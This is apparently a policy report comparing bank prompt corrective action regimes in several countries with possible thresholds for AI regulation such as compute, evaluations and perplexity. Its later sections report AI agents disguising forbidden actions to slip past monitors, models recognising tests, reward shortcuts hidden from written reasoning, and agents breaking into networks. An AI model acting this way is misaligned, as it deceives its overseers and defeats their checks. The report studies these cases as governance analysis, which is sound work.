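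Meanwhile, the agencies have been reducing and refocusing supervision. In October 2025 Bowman told staff that the Federal Reserve Board would cut its supervision and regulation division by about 30 percent by the end of 2026. The same month, the OCC and the FDIC proposed reserving formal criticisms mainly for practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. The agencies argue that examiners have spent too much time on procedures and paperwork and too little on serious financial risks. Bowman finished reorganizing the Federal Reserve's supervisory unit with the same aim in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks* (2026).

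In September, Bowman said that early findings from a new review she had commissioned of Silicon Valley Bank's failure supported her call for new reporting practices among supervisors (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*). The next month she set out a plan to organize supervision into five regions. The Federal Reserve also plans to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). Silicon Valley Bank received closer supervision only after it had grown enough to enter the program for large banks, so a higher threshold could delay closer supervision of the next fast-growing bank.

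The agencies have a reasonable case for focusing on financial risk, since most of the formal findings at Silicon Valley Bank did not concern liquidity or risk management. But if examiners wait until a weakness threatens material harm, they may act too late, the same problem that makes capital a poor early signal. The FDIC first criticized Signature Bank's liquidity planning in 2018, and for more than four years the weakness did no obvious damage to the bank's finances.

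## What happened where the model was copied?

Congress copied the tiers for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 1992 and for credit unions in 1998. Japan introduced its own version in 1998. India's central bank has used bad loans as a trigger since 2002, though US bank regulators never adopted the noncapital triggers that GAO wanted.

### Credit unions

A credit union is a cooperative that takes deposits from its members and lends to them. It has no stock to sell, so regulators can't order it to raise capital from investors, section 38's main remedy for banks. Congress therefore told the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions and runs their insurance fund, to design a system comparable to section 38 but suited to cooperatives whose boards are mostly volunteers.

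The statute, *12 USC 1790d*, bases the tiers mainly on the net worth ratio, which is a credit union's retained earnings divided by its total assets. The table compares the statute's main terms with those for banks.

| | Credit unions (net worth ratio) | Banks (leverage ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 7% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 6% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | below 6% | below 4% |
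| Significantly undercapitalized | below 4% | below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalized | below 2% | 2% or less (tangible equity) |
| Deadline for takeover or a documented alternative | 90 days | 90 days |
| Time before a decision to wait lapses | 180 days | 90 days |
| Start of the final test quarter | after 18 months | after 270 days |

Any credit union below the top tier must add at least 0.4 percent of its assets to its net worth each year. Suppose one has $100 million of assets and $5 million of net worth. If it sets aside the minimum $400,000 a year and doesn't grow, it will need two and a half years to become adequately capitalized and five years to reach the top tier. This slow pace helps justify both the higher thresholds and the longer deadlines. An undercapitalized credit union must also file a recovery plan, limit its growth and stop increasing its business lending.

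NCUA has less freedom than bank regulators to soften the system by lowering thresholds. Congress set NCUA's thresholds in the statute, and NCUA can lower them only if bank regulators lower their own minimum leverage ratio. But NCUA is both supervisor and insurer, so it can delay a closure without another agency's agreement.

GAO's *National Credit Union Administration* (2012) found better outcomes at credit unions than at banks. It tracked 275 credit unions that were in the three lowest tiers between January 2008 and June 2009. By June 2011, 19 percent had failed, 40 percent had merged with stronger credit unions, 2 percent had closed voluntarily and 39 percent were still operating. Of the 107 survivors, 70 had left the lower tiers. In GAO's earlier study of banks, 47 percent had failed.

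The higher thresholds probably explain part of the difference. A credit union with a ratio of 5.5 percent has to file a recovery plan, while a bank with the same leverage ratio may be well capitalized. The credit union system therefore includes many institutions that are further from failure. This is an advantage if early action helped them recover, but we can't tell from GAO's figures how many would have recovered without it.

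GAO was more critical of how NCUA handled the 85 credit unions that failed between January 2008 and June 2011. Sixteen never entered the lower tiers, and most of the other 69 entered them less than 180 days before they failed. NCUA took no other enforcement action against 42 of the 85 in their last two years. Yet examiners had usually recognized the danger in advance, giving 63 of the 85 an overall rating of 4, typically a year before failure.

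Credit unions that survived were more likely to have entered prompt corrective action at its mildest stage. GAO treats this as a sign that early action works, but a credit union whose capital collapses in one quarter will enter at a more severe stage and also be harder to save. Fraud or alleged fraud contributed to 29 of the failures, as it had at the First National Bank of Keystone.

The most expensive failures were at corporate credit unions, which Congress had exempted from the tiers. These institutions provide payment services, loans and investments to ordinary credit unions. Five of them, with 75 percent of the sector's assets, failed after investing heavily in mortgage securities without government backing. The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Report to the Congress on Actions Taken* (2012) put the losses at $10.8 billion to $15.1 billion. At the end of 2010, the insurance fund's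 accounts allowed for a loss of only about $0.8 billion on ordinary credit unions that had already failed.

Before the crisis, corporate credit unions needed capital of only 4 percent of their assets. NCUA created capital tiers for them afterward, with standards that became enforceable in October 2011. Having tiers before the crisis might have forced them to act earlier, but only if their reported capital had reflected the falling value of their securities.

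GAO also wanted NCUA to consider triggers other than capital. The Council replied that most credit unions flagged by the alternative measures had not failed or nearly failed. Such triggers raise the same false alarms at banks. Loan concentration caused trouble again in 2018, when losses to the fund rose sharply. GAO's *National Credit Union Administration* (2021) attributes the increase largely to three credit unions that had lent heavily against taxi medallions (licenses to operate cabs), which lost value.

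### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, keep some, and package others into securities they guarantee. In 1992, Congress created four capital classes for them, from adequately capitalized to critically undercapitalized, but left out the top class that banks have.

The minimum capital requirement was low, at $2.50 for every $100 of assets and 45 cents for every $100 of mortgages that the companies guaranteed but did not own. The critical level was about half that, at $1.25 and 25 cents. The companies also had to hold 30 percent more capital than they would need to survive a simulated shock to interest rates and mortgages.

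In June 2008, their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO, 2008), classified both companies as adequately capitalized as of March 31. A new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), took over at the end of July. In a letter dated August 22, FHFA proposed to classify Freddie Mac as adequately capitalized again (*Notice of Proposed Capital Classification at June 30, 2008*, 2008). Sixteen days later, on September 7, it placed both companies in conservatorship.

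The table gives the capital figures for June 30 that FHFA published after the takeover.

| $ billions | Fannie Mae | Freddie Mac |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital set by statute | 32.6 | 28.7 |
| Higher minimum set by the regulator | 37.5 | 34.5 |
| Core capital held | 47.0 | 37.1 |
| Risk-based requirement | 36.3 | 20.1 |
| Total capital held | 55.6 | 42.9 |

Both companies met every requirement, but FHFA used its discretion to classify them as undercapitalized as of June 30. It announced this only after taking them over. Its reasons included worsening credit losses and earnings prospects, the market downturn in July and August, and the companies' inability to raise capital or borrow on normal terms. It also doubted the quality of their capital, a growing share of which was intangible assets.

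Even that downgrade would not have required a takeover, since undercapitalized was two classes above the one that normally leads to conservatorship. But the law also allowed FHFA to take over a company for several reasons unrelated to its capital class, such as an unsafe condition or a likely inability to pay its debts. FHFA relied instead on its judgment of the companies' condition, saying that their capital structures were "antiquated" and inadequate for the market they faced.

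The regulator had also eased its own capital requirement shortly beforehand. It had made the companies hold 30 percent more capital than the statutory minimum because of weaknesses in their accounting and controls. In March 2008 it cut this surcharge to 20 percent, partly because they had promised to raise new capital, and in May it cut Fannie Mae's to 15 percent. Fannie Mae's core capital rose by $4.3 billion between March and June, but Freddie Mac's fell by $1.2 billion. With the original surcharge, Freddie Mac would have needed $37.3 billion at the end of June, about $0.2 billion more than it had.

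Congress had tightened the system on July 30, when it created FHFA. According to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Supervisory actions applicable to significantly undercapitalized regulated entities*, the regulator could previously choose whether to impose measures such as limits on growth when a company was significantly undercapitalized. Now it had to take at least one. The change did not affect the outcome because neither company's reported capital was low enough to trigger it. FHFA suspended the classifications during the conservatorship because the Treasury had agreed to keep both companies' net worth positive.

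The takeover is evidence for keeping a discretionary power to act alongside mandatory tiers. It is also stronger evidence against this set of tiers than the 2023 bank failures are against section 38, because the companies' main problem was mortgage losses, which capital requirements are supposed to cover.

### Japan

Japanese banks had lent heavily to property companies before land prices collapsed in the early 1990s. The government responded at first with forbearance. The Bank of England's *Dealing with a banking crisis* suggests this may have increased the banks' eventual losses. The Ministry of Finance proposed a system of prompt corrective action in 1995, and it took effect in April 1998 for internationally active banks and a year later for the others (Himino 2021, *The Japanese Banking Crisis*). A bank slightly below the minimum capital ratio had to submit a plan to raise more capital,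 and regulators could order a deeply undercapitalized one to stop banking.

The system began just as banks' reported capital was losing credibility. In March 1998, the Long-Term Credit Bank of Japan, one of the largest lenders in the world, reported a capital ratio of more than 10 percent. That month the government put 1.8 trillion yen of capital into 21 banks. Hoshi and Ito (2004), in *Financial regulation in Japan*, say it did so without examining the banks' assets and liabilities.

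In October, inspectors found that the Long-Term Credit Bank's unrealized losses on securities exceeded its capital, and the government nationalized the bank. A later assessment put its net worth at minus 2.7 trillion yen, or minus 11 percent of its assets. The bank's reported capital ratio was high enough that it would not even have had to file a plan.

Japan then changed the measurements and the regulator. A new supervisory agency, separate from the Ministry of Finance, began work in June 1998. It counted loans as bad after three months of missed payments instead of six, and it included some loans with easier terms than the market offered. The new definition raised the major banks' bad loans for March 1998 from 16 trillion yen to 22 trillion. In October, parliament doubled the public money available for failed and weak banks to 60 trillion yen, so the new agency, unlike FSLIC in the 1980s,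 could afford to act on what its inspectors found.

Regulators closed or nationalized seven banks between October 1998 and October 1999, and then none until December 2001. They also took fewer corrective actions over time. The table adds up Hoshi and Ito's counts for banks, credit unions and other cooperative lenders.

| Year to June | Banks | Cooperative lenders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 5 | 13 | 18 |
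| 2000 | 1 | 31 | 32 |
| 2001 | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| 2002 | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| 2003 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Hoshi and Ito argue that regulators became more cautious after July 2000, when the agency took over writing banking rules as well as supervision. Closing a bank could now embarrass colleagues who had designed the rules. Banks' bad loans grew faster in 2000 and 2001, which is good evidence that regulators slowed down for the wrong reasons and not because banks had become healthier. But the reorganization explains only part of the slowdown. Actions against banks had already fallen from five to one in the year before, and Hoshi and Ito also blame changes of leadership.

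Heizo Takenaka took over the agency in September 2002 and pressed for stricter valuation. Banks had been counting deferred tax assets as capital. These assets reduce future tax bills, so they are worth something only if the bank makes taxable profits. In 2003 the auditor of Resona, a major bank, accepted only a small amount of them. Resona's capital ratio fell to 2.07 percent, about half of the required 4 percent, and the government put in about 1.9 trillion yen. Regulators acted only after the auditor's decision lowered the ratio, although the decision did not change Resona's loans.

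Japan also extended the system to insurers in April 1999, with less success. Eight insurers failed after that, and regulators had ordered corrective action at only one of them, Taisho Life. Hoshi and Ito cite research that attributes the lack of orders to generous rules for calculating an insurer's capital. To comply with its order, Taisho sold shares to an investment firm whose president then sold Taisho dubious financial products until police arrested him for fraud. The episode cost policyholders an estimated additional 8.5 billion yen. An institution that has to raise capital quickly may not be able to choose its investors carefully.

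Stricter supervision may also have reduced lending when the economy was already weak. Himino cites an estimate that the credit crunch lowered Japan's growth rate by 1.6 percentage points, though tax increases and a financial crisis elsewhere in Asia hurt the economy at the same time. Wako Watanabe and colleagues (2009) studied individual banks from 1993 to 2007 and found that large capital injections increased lending, but more lenient accounting did not increase it overall. Replacing a weak bank's capital therefore seems a better way to protect borrowers than overlooking its losses.

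### India

The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, introduced its system in December 2002 and modeled it on the American one. The Indian system used capital, bad loans and profitability as triggers, and a bank that breached any of them could face restrictions. A 2017 revision added common equity and a leverage ratio. The Reserve Bank of India's *Prompt Corrective Action (PCA) Framework for Scheduled Commercial Banks* (2021) dropped profitability as a trigger from January 2022 and set the following thresholds.

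| Measure | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad loans after provisions, as a share of net loans | 6% to below 9% | 9% to below 12% | 12% or more |
| Shortfall in total capital (percentage points) | up to 2.5 | over 2.5, up to 4 | over 4 |
| Shortfall in common equity (percentage points) | up to 1.625 | over 1.625, up to 3.125 | over 3.125 |
| Shortfall in leverage ratio (percentage points) | up to 0.5 | over 0.5, up to 1 | over 1 |
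| Mandatory action added | Limits on dividends; owners must add capital | Limits on new branches | Limits on capital spending |

A bank with ample capital can therefore face restrictions because 7 percent of its loans have gone bad. But the consequences are milder than in the United States. The Reserve Bank chooses most measures from a long optional list, which includes limits on lending and the removal of managers, and it has no deadline for closing a bank. It "may" act when a bank crosses a threshold, so even the first step is left to its judgment. To leave prompt corrective action, a bank must avoid any breach for four quarters in a row and satisfy the Reserve Bank that its recovery will last.

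Adding bad loans as a trigger did not solve the measurement problem. Bhamidipati, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Credit Supply Shocks, Reallocation, and Real Economic Outcomes*, report that the system had little success at first because banks' accounts hid their true condition. After the 2008 crisis, the Reserve Bank let banks set aside less money for loans whose terms they had eased, which gave them an incentive to relabel defaults as restructured loans. The Reserve Bank withdrew this concession from 2013, and a special review of banks' loans then forced banks to recognize many more as bad.

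By October 2018, 12 banks were under restrictions, 11 of them state-owned. Viral Acharya (2018), then a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank, said in his speech *Prompt Corrective Action* that the 11 had made 18.5 percent of all bank loans. Their lending grew by more than 10 percent in 2014 but was shrinking by 2016. The review of bad loans probably caused part of this decline, since the Reserve Bank did not impose the last restrictions until January 2018.

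The 11 banks' capital ratios stopped falling, and the money they had set aside against bad loans rose from less than 40 percent of those loans to about 50 percent. But the government had also put 635 billion rupees into the banks over two financial years, so their recovery is weak evidence that the restrictions themselves worked. By February 2019 the Reserve Bank had released six of the 12 banks from the restrictions, as Namrata Acharya and Abhijit Lele report in *Off the PCA hook, banks bet on loans to small biz*.

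The government thought the restrictions were holding back growth and wanted them loosened, according to Drishti IAS, a training site for civil service candidates. Viral Acharya replied that healthier banks had more than made up for the lost lending, and that total bank credit, excluding loans for food purchases, was growing at close to 10 percent a year or more. Those totals support his claim for the economy as a whole, but they don't show whether the restricted banks' own customers found other lenders.

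Bhamidipati and colleagues use records of secured loans to 14,928 companies between 2013 and 2019. They compare how lending changed at restricted banks after the restrictions began with how it changed at other banks over the same period. Restricted banks cut their lending mainly to high-risk firms, those whose profits covered less than twice their interest payments. High-risk firms that had borrowed repeatedly from those banks mostly failed to replace the credit, and their sales fell by about 18 percent relative to other firms. Low-risk firms in the affected industries received relatively more credit and invested more.

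The restrictions therefore deprived some firms of credit, but probably not the economy as a whole. Some of those firms may have been worth saving, since the study's definition of high risk is broader than insolvency. The study's estimates also depend on which banks the Reserve Bank chose to restrict, because it did not restrict every bank that breached the thresholds. This is less of a concern because the results were similar when the study used the breaches themselves to predict restrictions. One of the study's four authors works at a research center that the Reserve Bank promotes.

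Restrictions may also have helped banks collect their loans. Borrowers have less reason to repay a bank they expect to fail, because it may not be around to lend to them again. *Preventing Defaults in Response to Deteriorating Bank Health* compares Indian banks on either side of the entry thresholds and finds that intervention reduced defaults of this kind. It suggests that borrowers took the intervention as a sign that their bank would survive. In the United States, by contrast, the fear was that a public trigger would start a run.

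### National ladders without an international enforcer

Japan and India adopted prompt corrective action though no treaty required it, and each enforced its own escalating restrictions through its own regulator. International agreements gave their banks a common capital ratio, but no international body could compel either country to inspect its banks' loans or act on a breach. Japan's Long-Term Credit Bank calculated its own Basel ratio, which it put at more than 10 percent. Foreign investors could sell the bank's shares, as some did in June 1998, but only the Japanese government could take it over.

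National control also let each country soften the system where it was hardest to enforce. India's Reserve Bank had limited authority over state-owned banks, which most needed restrictions, and the government that owned them also asked for looser rules. Duties for AI developers that depended on several states would face the same difficulty if a state had a stake in the developer it was supposed to restrain.

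## What could an AI rule measure in place of capital?

In every version of prompt corrective action, regulators act when a measured quantity, nearly always capital, reaches a set level. An AI system has no capital, so a rule that increased developers' duties at successive warning thresholds would have to measure something else.

### The cushion and the danger

Capital measures how much protection depositors and the insurer have against a bank's losses, whereas most AI thresholds measure the source of the danger, through training compute or capability evaluations. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and a capability evaluation tests what the model can do. Neither measure depends on how good the developer's safeguards are.

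Such measures resemble the denominator of a capital ratio. Risk-weighted assets, the denominator, estimate how much a bank has at risk, while capital, the numerator, shows how much it can afford to lose. A bank that doubles its risky lending stays in the same tier if it also doubles its capital. Under a pure capability threshold, a developer would face heavier duties as its model grew stronger, even if its safeguards had improved faster. The developer could also let its safeguards weaken without triggering any new duties.

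The closer counterpart to a capital ratio is therefore the margin by which safeguards exceed what a system's capabilities require. Developers already reason this way to some extent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards. But deciding which safeguards are sufficient takes judgment, and there is no accepted way to quantify the margin.

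A regulator can subtract a bank's debts from its assets because both are in dollars, but capability scores and safeguards have no common unit. A regulator could instead test the whole AI system with its safeguards running and count the forbidden actions that get through. Suppose an AI agent attempts 1,000 forbidden actions in a test and a monitoring program stops 990 of them. The agent's successor makes the same attempts but disguises them better, and the monitor stops 950. The monitor's success rate falls only from 99 to 95 percent, but the number of forbidden actions that get through rises from 10 to 50.

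In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power. Of these, the measure of oversight comes closest to a capital cushion. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly argues that progress in monitoring deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

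Even a good measure of the margin would behave differently from capital. A bank that loses $5 million has $5 million less capital, but the rest can still absorb losses. If one person finds a way around a safeguard and publishes it, the safeguard may be nearly worthless the next day. That makes the margin more like Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity, which could disappear in a day. A system may also pass a test because the testers were unskilled or because the model detected that it was being tested. For now, a regulator could use such tests to check a developer's claims about its safeguards, but would need other measures for most thresholds.

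### Four tests from the banking record

The history of bank regulation suggests four tests for any measure that triggers duties:

- **Defined in advance.** The Federal Home Loan Bank Board rewrote its accounting rules during the thrift crisis and so avoided having to act.
- **Reported regularly.** Banks file Call Reports every quarter.
- **Early enough to leave time to act.** Capital often fails this test because banks recognize losses late.
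- **Hard to manipulate.** IndyMac stayed in the top tier with a backdated payment, and Silicon Valley Bank improved its stress test results by changing the assumptions.

Capital is useful even though it doesn't pass all four tests, so an AI measure could be too. The table roughly compares four candidates with capital.

| Measure | Defined in advance | Reported regularly | Early enough | Hard to manipulate |
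|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | Yes | Yes, every quarter | Often not | Partly |
| Training compute | Yes | Easy | Yes, before training starts | Mostly, but its meaning changes |
| Capability evaluations | Partly, because tests wear out | Possible but costly | Only if testing comes before use | Partly |
| Incident counts | Difficult | Easy | No | No |
| Perplexity | Yes, with an agreed text and unit | Easy | Yes, partway through training | No |

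### Training compute

A developer can estimate compute before training begins. A common approximation multiplies six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal values) and the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ operations to identify the most advanced models, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

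That threshold now misses some of the models it was meant to catch. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the later stages of training, though a commenter there points out that the largest models may still have used more.

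The cause is better algorithms, which get more capability from each operation. According to 机器之心, Anthropic thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish says that a 10²⁶-operation threshold on its own left this incident outside regulation.

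Compute is therefore most useful as a crude backstop, like the leverage ratio. A developer can't easily disguise a very large training run, but regulators can no longer assume that a smaller run produces a weak model.

### Capability evaluations

Evaluations measure danger more directly. To find out whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, testers can ask novices to simulate the main steps, giving only some of them access to the model. The difference in success rates between the two groups shows how much the model helps.

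Such tests become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The best score was 43.9 percent in 2020. GPT-4 later scored 86.4 percent, GPT-4o 88.7 percent and GPT-4.1 90.2 percent. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent. A rule that increased duties at 95 percent would never have taken effect, however capable the models became.

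An index that combines many tests stays useful longer than a single test, because harder tests can replace those that have become too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index works this way, and Anthropic has an internal version. But an index score still depends on how the tester runs the model. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic used its best internal settings for Claude and the public settings for OpenAI's models, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. A regulator would have to specify the settings, since a developer near a threshold would have reason to choose ones that lower its score.

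Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, concluded that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role policymakers expected. This is a serious warning because companies' commitments to act at certain capability levels depend on such tests. But it is a weaker objection than the one against compute, because even a flawed test of hacking ability measures hacking ability, and developers can build a better one.

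### Incident counts

A rule could count incidents, which are real events rather than predictions like test results. But the count, like a bank's realized losses, rises only after something has gone wrong. Companies with better monitoring will also find more incidents, so a rule that punished high counts would reward companies that look less carefully.

A low count can also be poor evidence of safety. If a system completes 1,000 tasks without an incident, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3 percent (three divided by the number of tasks gives a rough upper limit at 95 percent confidence). At a million tasks a day, that rate would mean about 3,000 incidents. The estimate assumes that the first 1,000 tasks were typical and that someone would have noticed any incident.

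Incidents are better used to test the other measures. If serious incidents keep happening with models below every threshold, as in the Hugging Face case, the thresholds are probably in the wrong place.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that developers already calculate. A language model learns in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards it for doing well at tasks such as writing code.

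Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage, with lower values meaning better predictions. At each position in a test passage, the tester takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The pretraining loss is the average of −log *p*, and perplexity is the exponential of that average. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

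Pachocki (2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*) published OpenAI's own figures and argued that perplexity could support shared safety standards. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) quoted the central proposal. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a specified milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

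Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.732. Another improvement of the same size would bring the loss to about 0.70. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on November 30, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up.

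The proposal has an advantage over a plain capability threshold because it ties a measure of danger to a condition on the cushion. Developers can also measure perplexity before reinforcement learning begins, which leaves time to act. Unlike exam scores, perplexity doesn't bunch up near 100 percent, though nobody knows how low it can go.

Comparing developers is harder. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 104 on the same passage. If one developer splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.65. If a rule set a minimum of 0.70, only the second would be in breach. Measuring loss per character of a shared text would solve this particular problem, and OpenAI researchers quickly said such an adjustment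 would be easy.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's loss figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Most importantly, loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table compares loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, as 机器之心 reports them. The two companies' losses are on different scales, so they can only be compared within a company.

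| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. OpenAI's longer record supports this. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that perplexity hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training.

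Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. They could change how training winds down, add other training objectives, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a worse figure would do the developer almost no harm. To lower a capability score, by contrast, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

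*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero. The model could still be very capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z. A developer could raise its model's perplexity less noticeably by making the model give almost no probability to one token in every thousand. If each of those tokens had a loss of 30, a true average loss of 0.70 would rise to about 0.73, an increase as large as the gap between OpenAI's two latest models.

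An auditor who checked which tokens accounted for the loss would catch this trick. Other cases are less clear, because a developer might have good reasons to switch to a training objective other than next-token prediction. Davidmanheim considers perplexity harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but easy to game for a developer that deliberately worsens its own score.

Kaplan also argues that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of the intended behavior. In Anthropic's automated tests of misaligned behavior, where lower scores are better, four recent models, ordered from smallest to largest, scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67.

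This evidence is weak because it covers four models from one company, and the largest was also the best at recognizing that it was being tested, which could have improved its score. Models with lower loss are also harder to monitor, because they can do more without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan acknowledges this but expects monitoring models to improve as well.

The objection about reinforcement learning is much stronger because it rests largely on OpenAI's own figures. It rules out perplexity as the only measure, but OpenAI had proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be worth having even as a simple rule, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance. They worry more that developers would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, so capabilities could jump if a developer broke the limit or someone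 stole the methods.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. Faisal reports that Anthropic also wants developers to score each model's capabilities after all training, check whether the model can evade the programs that monitor it, and track how much AI is speeding up AI research. The evasion tests matter most for a counterpart to capital, because they compare a model's ability directly with the safeguard meant to contain it.

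### Google's training penalty and hidden losses

Pressure on a measure can make it unreliable even when nobody is trying to cheat. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which it accidentally applied a penalty to a model's written reasoning. The penalty was for taking shortcuts, which are ways of getting credit for a task without doing it properly.

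Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. A regulator who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

This resembles the thrift crisis, when the Bank Board's accounting rules made most insolvent thrifts look solvent. In both cases, there was pressure to improve the reported figure, and it improved far more than the underlying condition did. Google cites the episode to illustrate why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

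But the two cases differ in their cause and in the chances of discovery. Bank managers who hide a bad loan generally know what they are doing, and regulators can punish them. Nobody at Google chose to hide the shortcuts, and the model need not have intended to either. Training penalized reasoning that mentioned a shortcut, so reasoning that left it out became more common.

A bad loan also tends to be discovered eventually, because the borrower stops paying and the bank runs short of cash. A shortcut that a model leaves out of its written reasoning may never be discovered unless someone checks the work itself. An examiner who distrusts a loan file can have the property appraised, but written reasoning is one of the few ways to see how a model reached its answer. If training makes that reasoning less informative, the regulator loses evidence that may be hard to replace.

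One accidental run isn't enough to establish how large the effect would be elsewhere, but it suggests that regulators should withhold some tests from developers so that nobody can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident.

### How often would developers have to report?

Banks report every quarter, which may be too slow for AI. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended test network run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. On December 1, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had compromised this simulated company network in every run they completed, though it had not deliberately planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never compromised that network.

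The models had some help because the institute had turned off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The results therefore show how the danger grew, but little about the margin of safety. Even so, going from the easiest network to the hardest in about eight months is very fast by the standards of bank supervision.

Suppose a rule divided that progress into three tiers, so that the best models spent about 80 days in each. On the banks' schedule, a regulator might not learn of a change early in a quarter for about 120 days, including 30 days for filing. A developer could pass through an entire tier in that time, just as many banks skipped tiers after 2007. Monthly reports due within a week would cut the longest delay to about 38 days and leave six weeks to respond.

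AI capabilities often rise in jumps, when a developer finishes a new model. Anthropic had internal models that scored 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November on its capability index, according to 机器之心. Its strongest released model scored 179.4. A rule that covered only released models would have missed the September and November models, the two most capable.

A better schedule would therefore combine frequent routine reports with a full evaluation of each new model before the developer uses it internally. Section 38 similarly gives a bank 15 days to report a change that would lower its tier. Perplexity could help here despite its weaknesses. Kaplan notes that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so a rule could require the developer to start testing early if loss falls sharply. A false alarm would lead only to some unnecessary tests.

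The tests should also record partial progress. If a regulator records only whether a model took over the whole network, the result can jump from no successes to success in every run without warning. Counting how many stages of the attack each model completed would probably show the danger sooner.

### When a measure stops tracking its purpose

The trouble with the compute threshold is an example of what legal scholars Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock call governance misspecification. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* (2024) describes rules that rely on a proxy, a term or number that stands in for what lawmakers actually care about. If technology changes or the drafting was careless, the proxy can stop serving its purpose and make the rule useless or even harmful.

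In 1992, for example, Congress required makers of digital audio recorders to include copy controls and pay royalties. An early MP3 player did much of what had worried Congress, but in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in *RIAA v. Diamond Multimedia* that it didn't meet the law's definition of such a recorder, partly because it copied music from a computer's hard drive.

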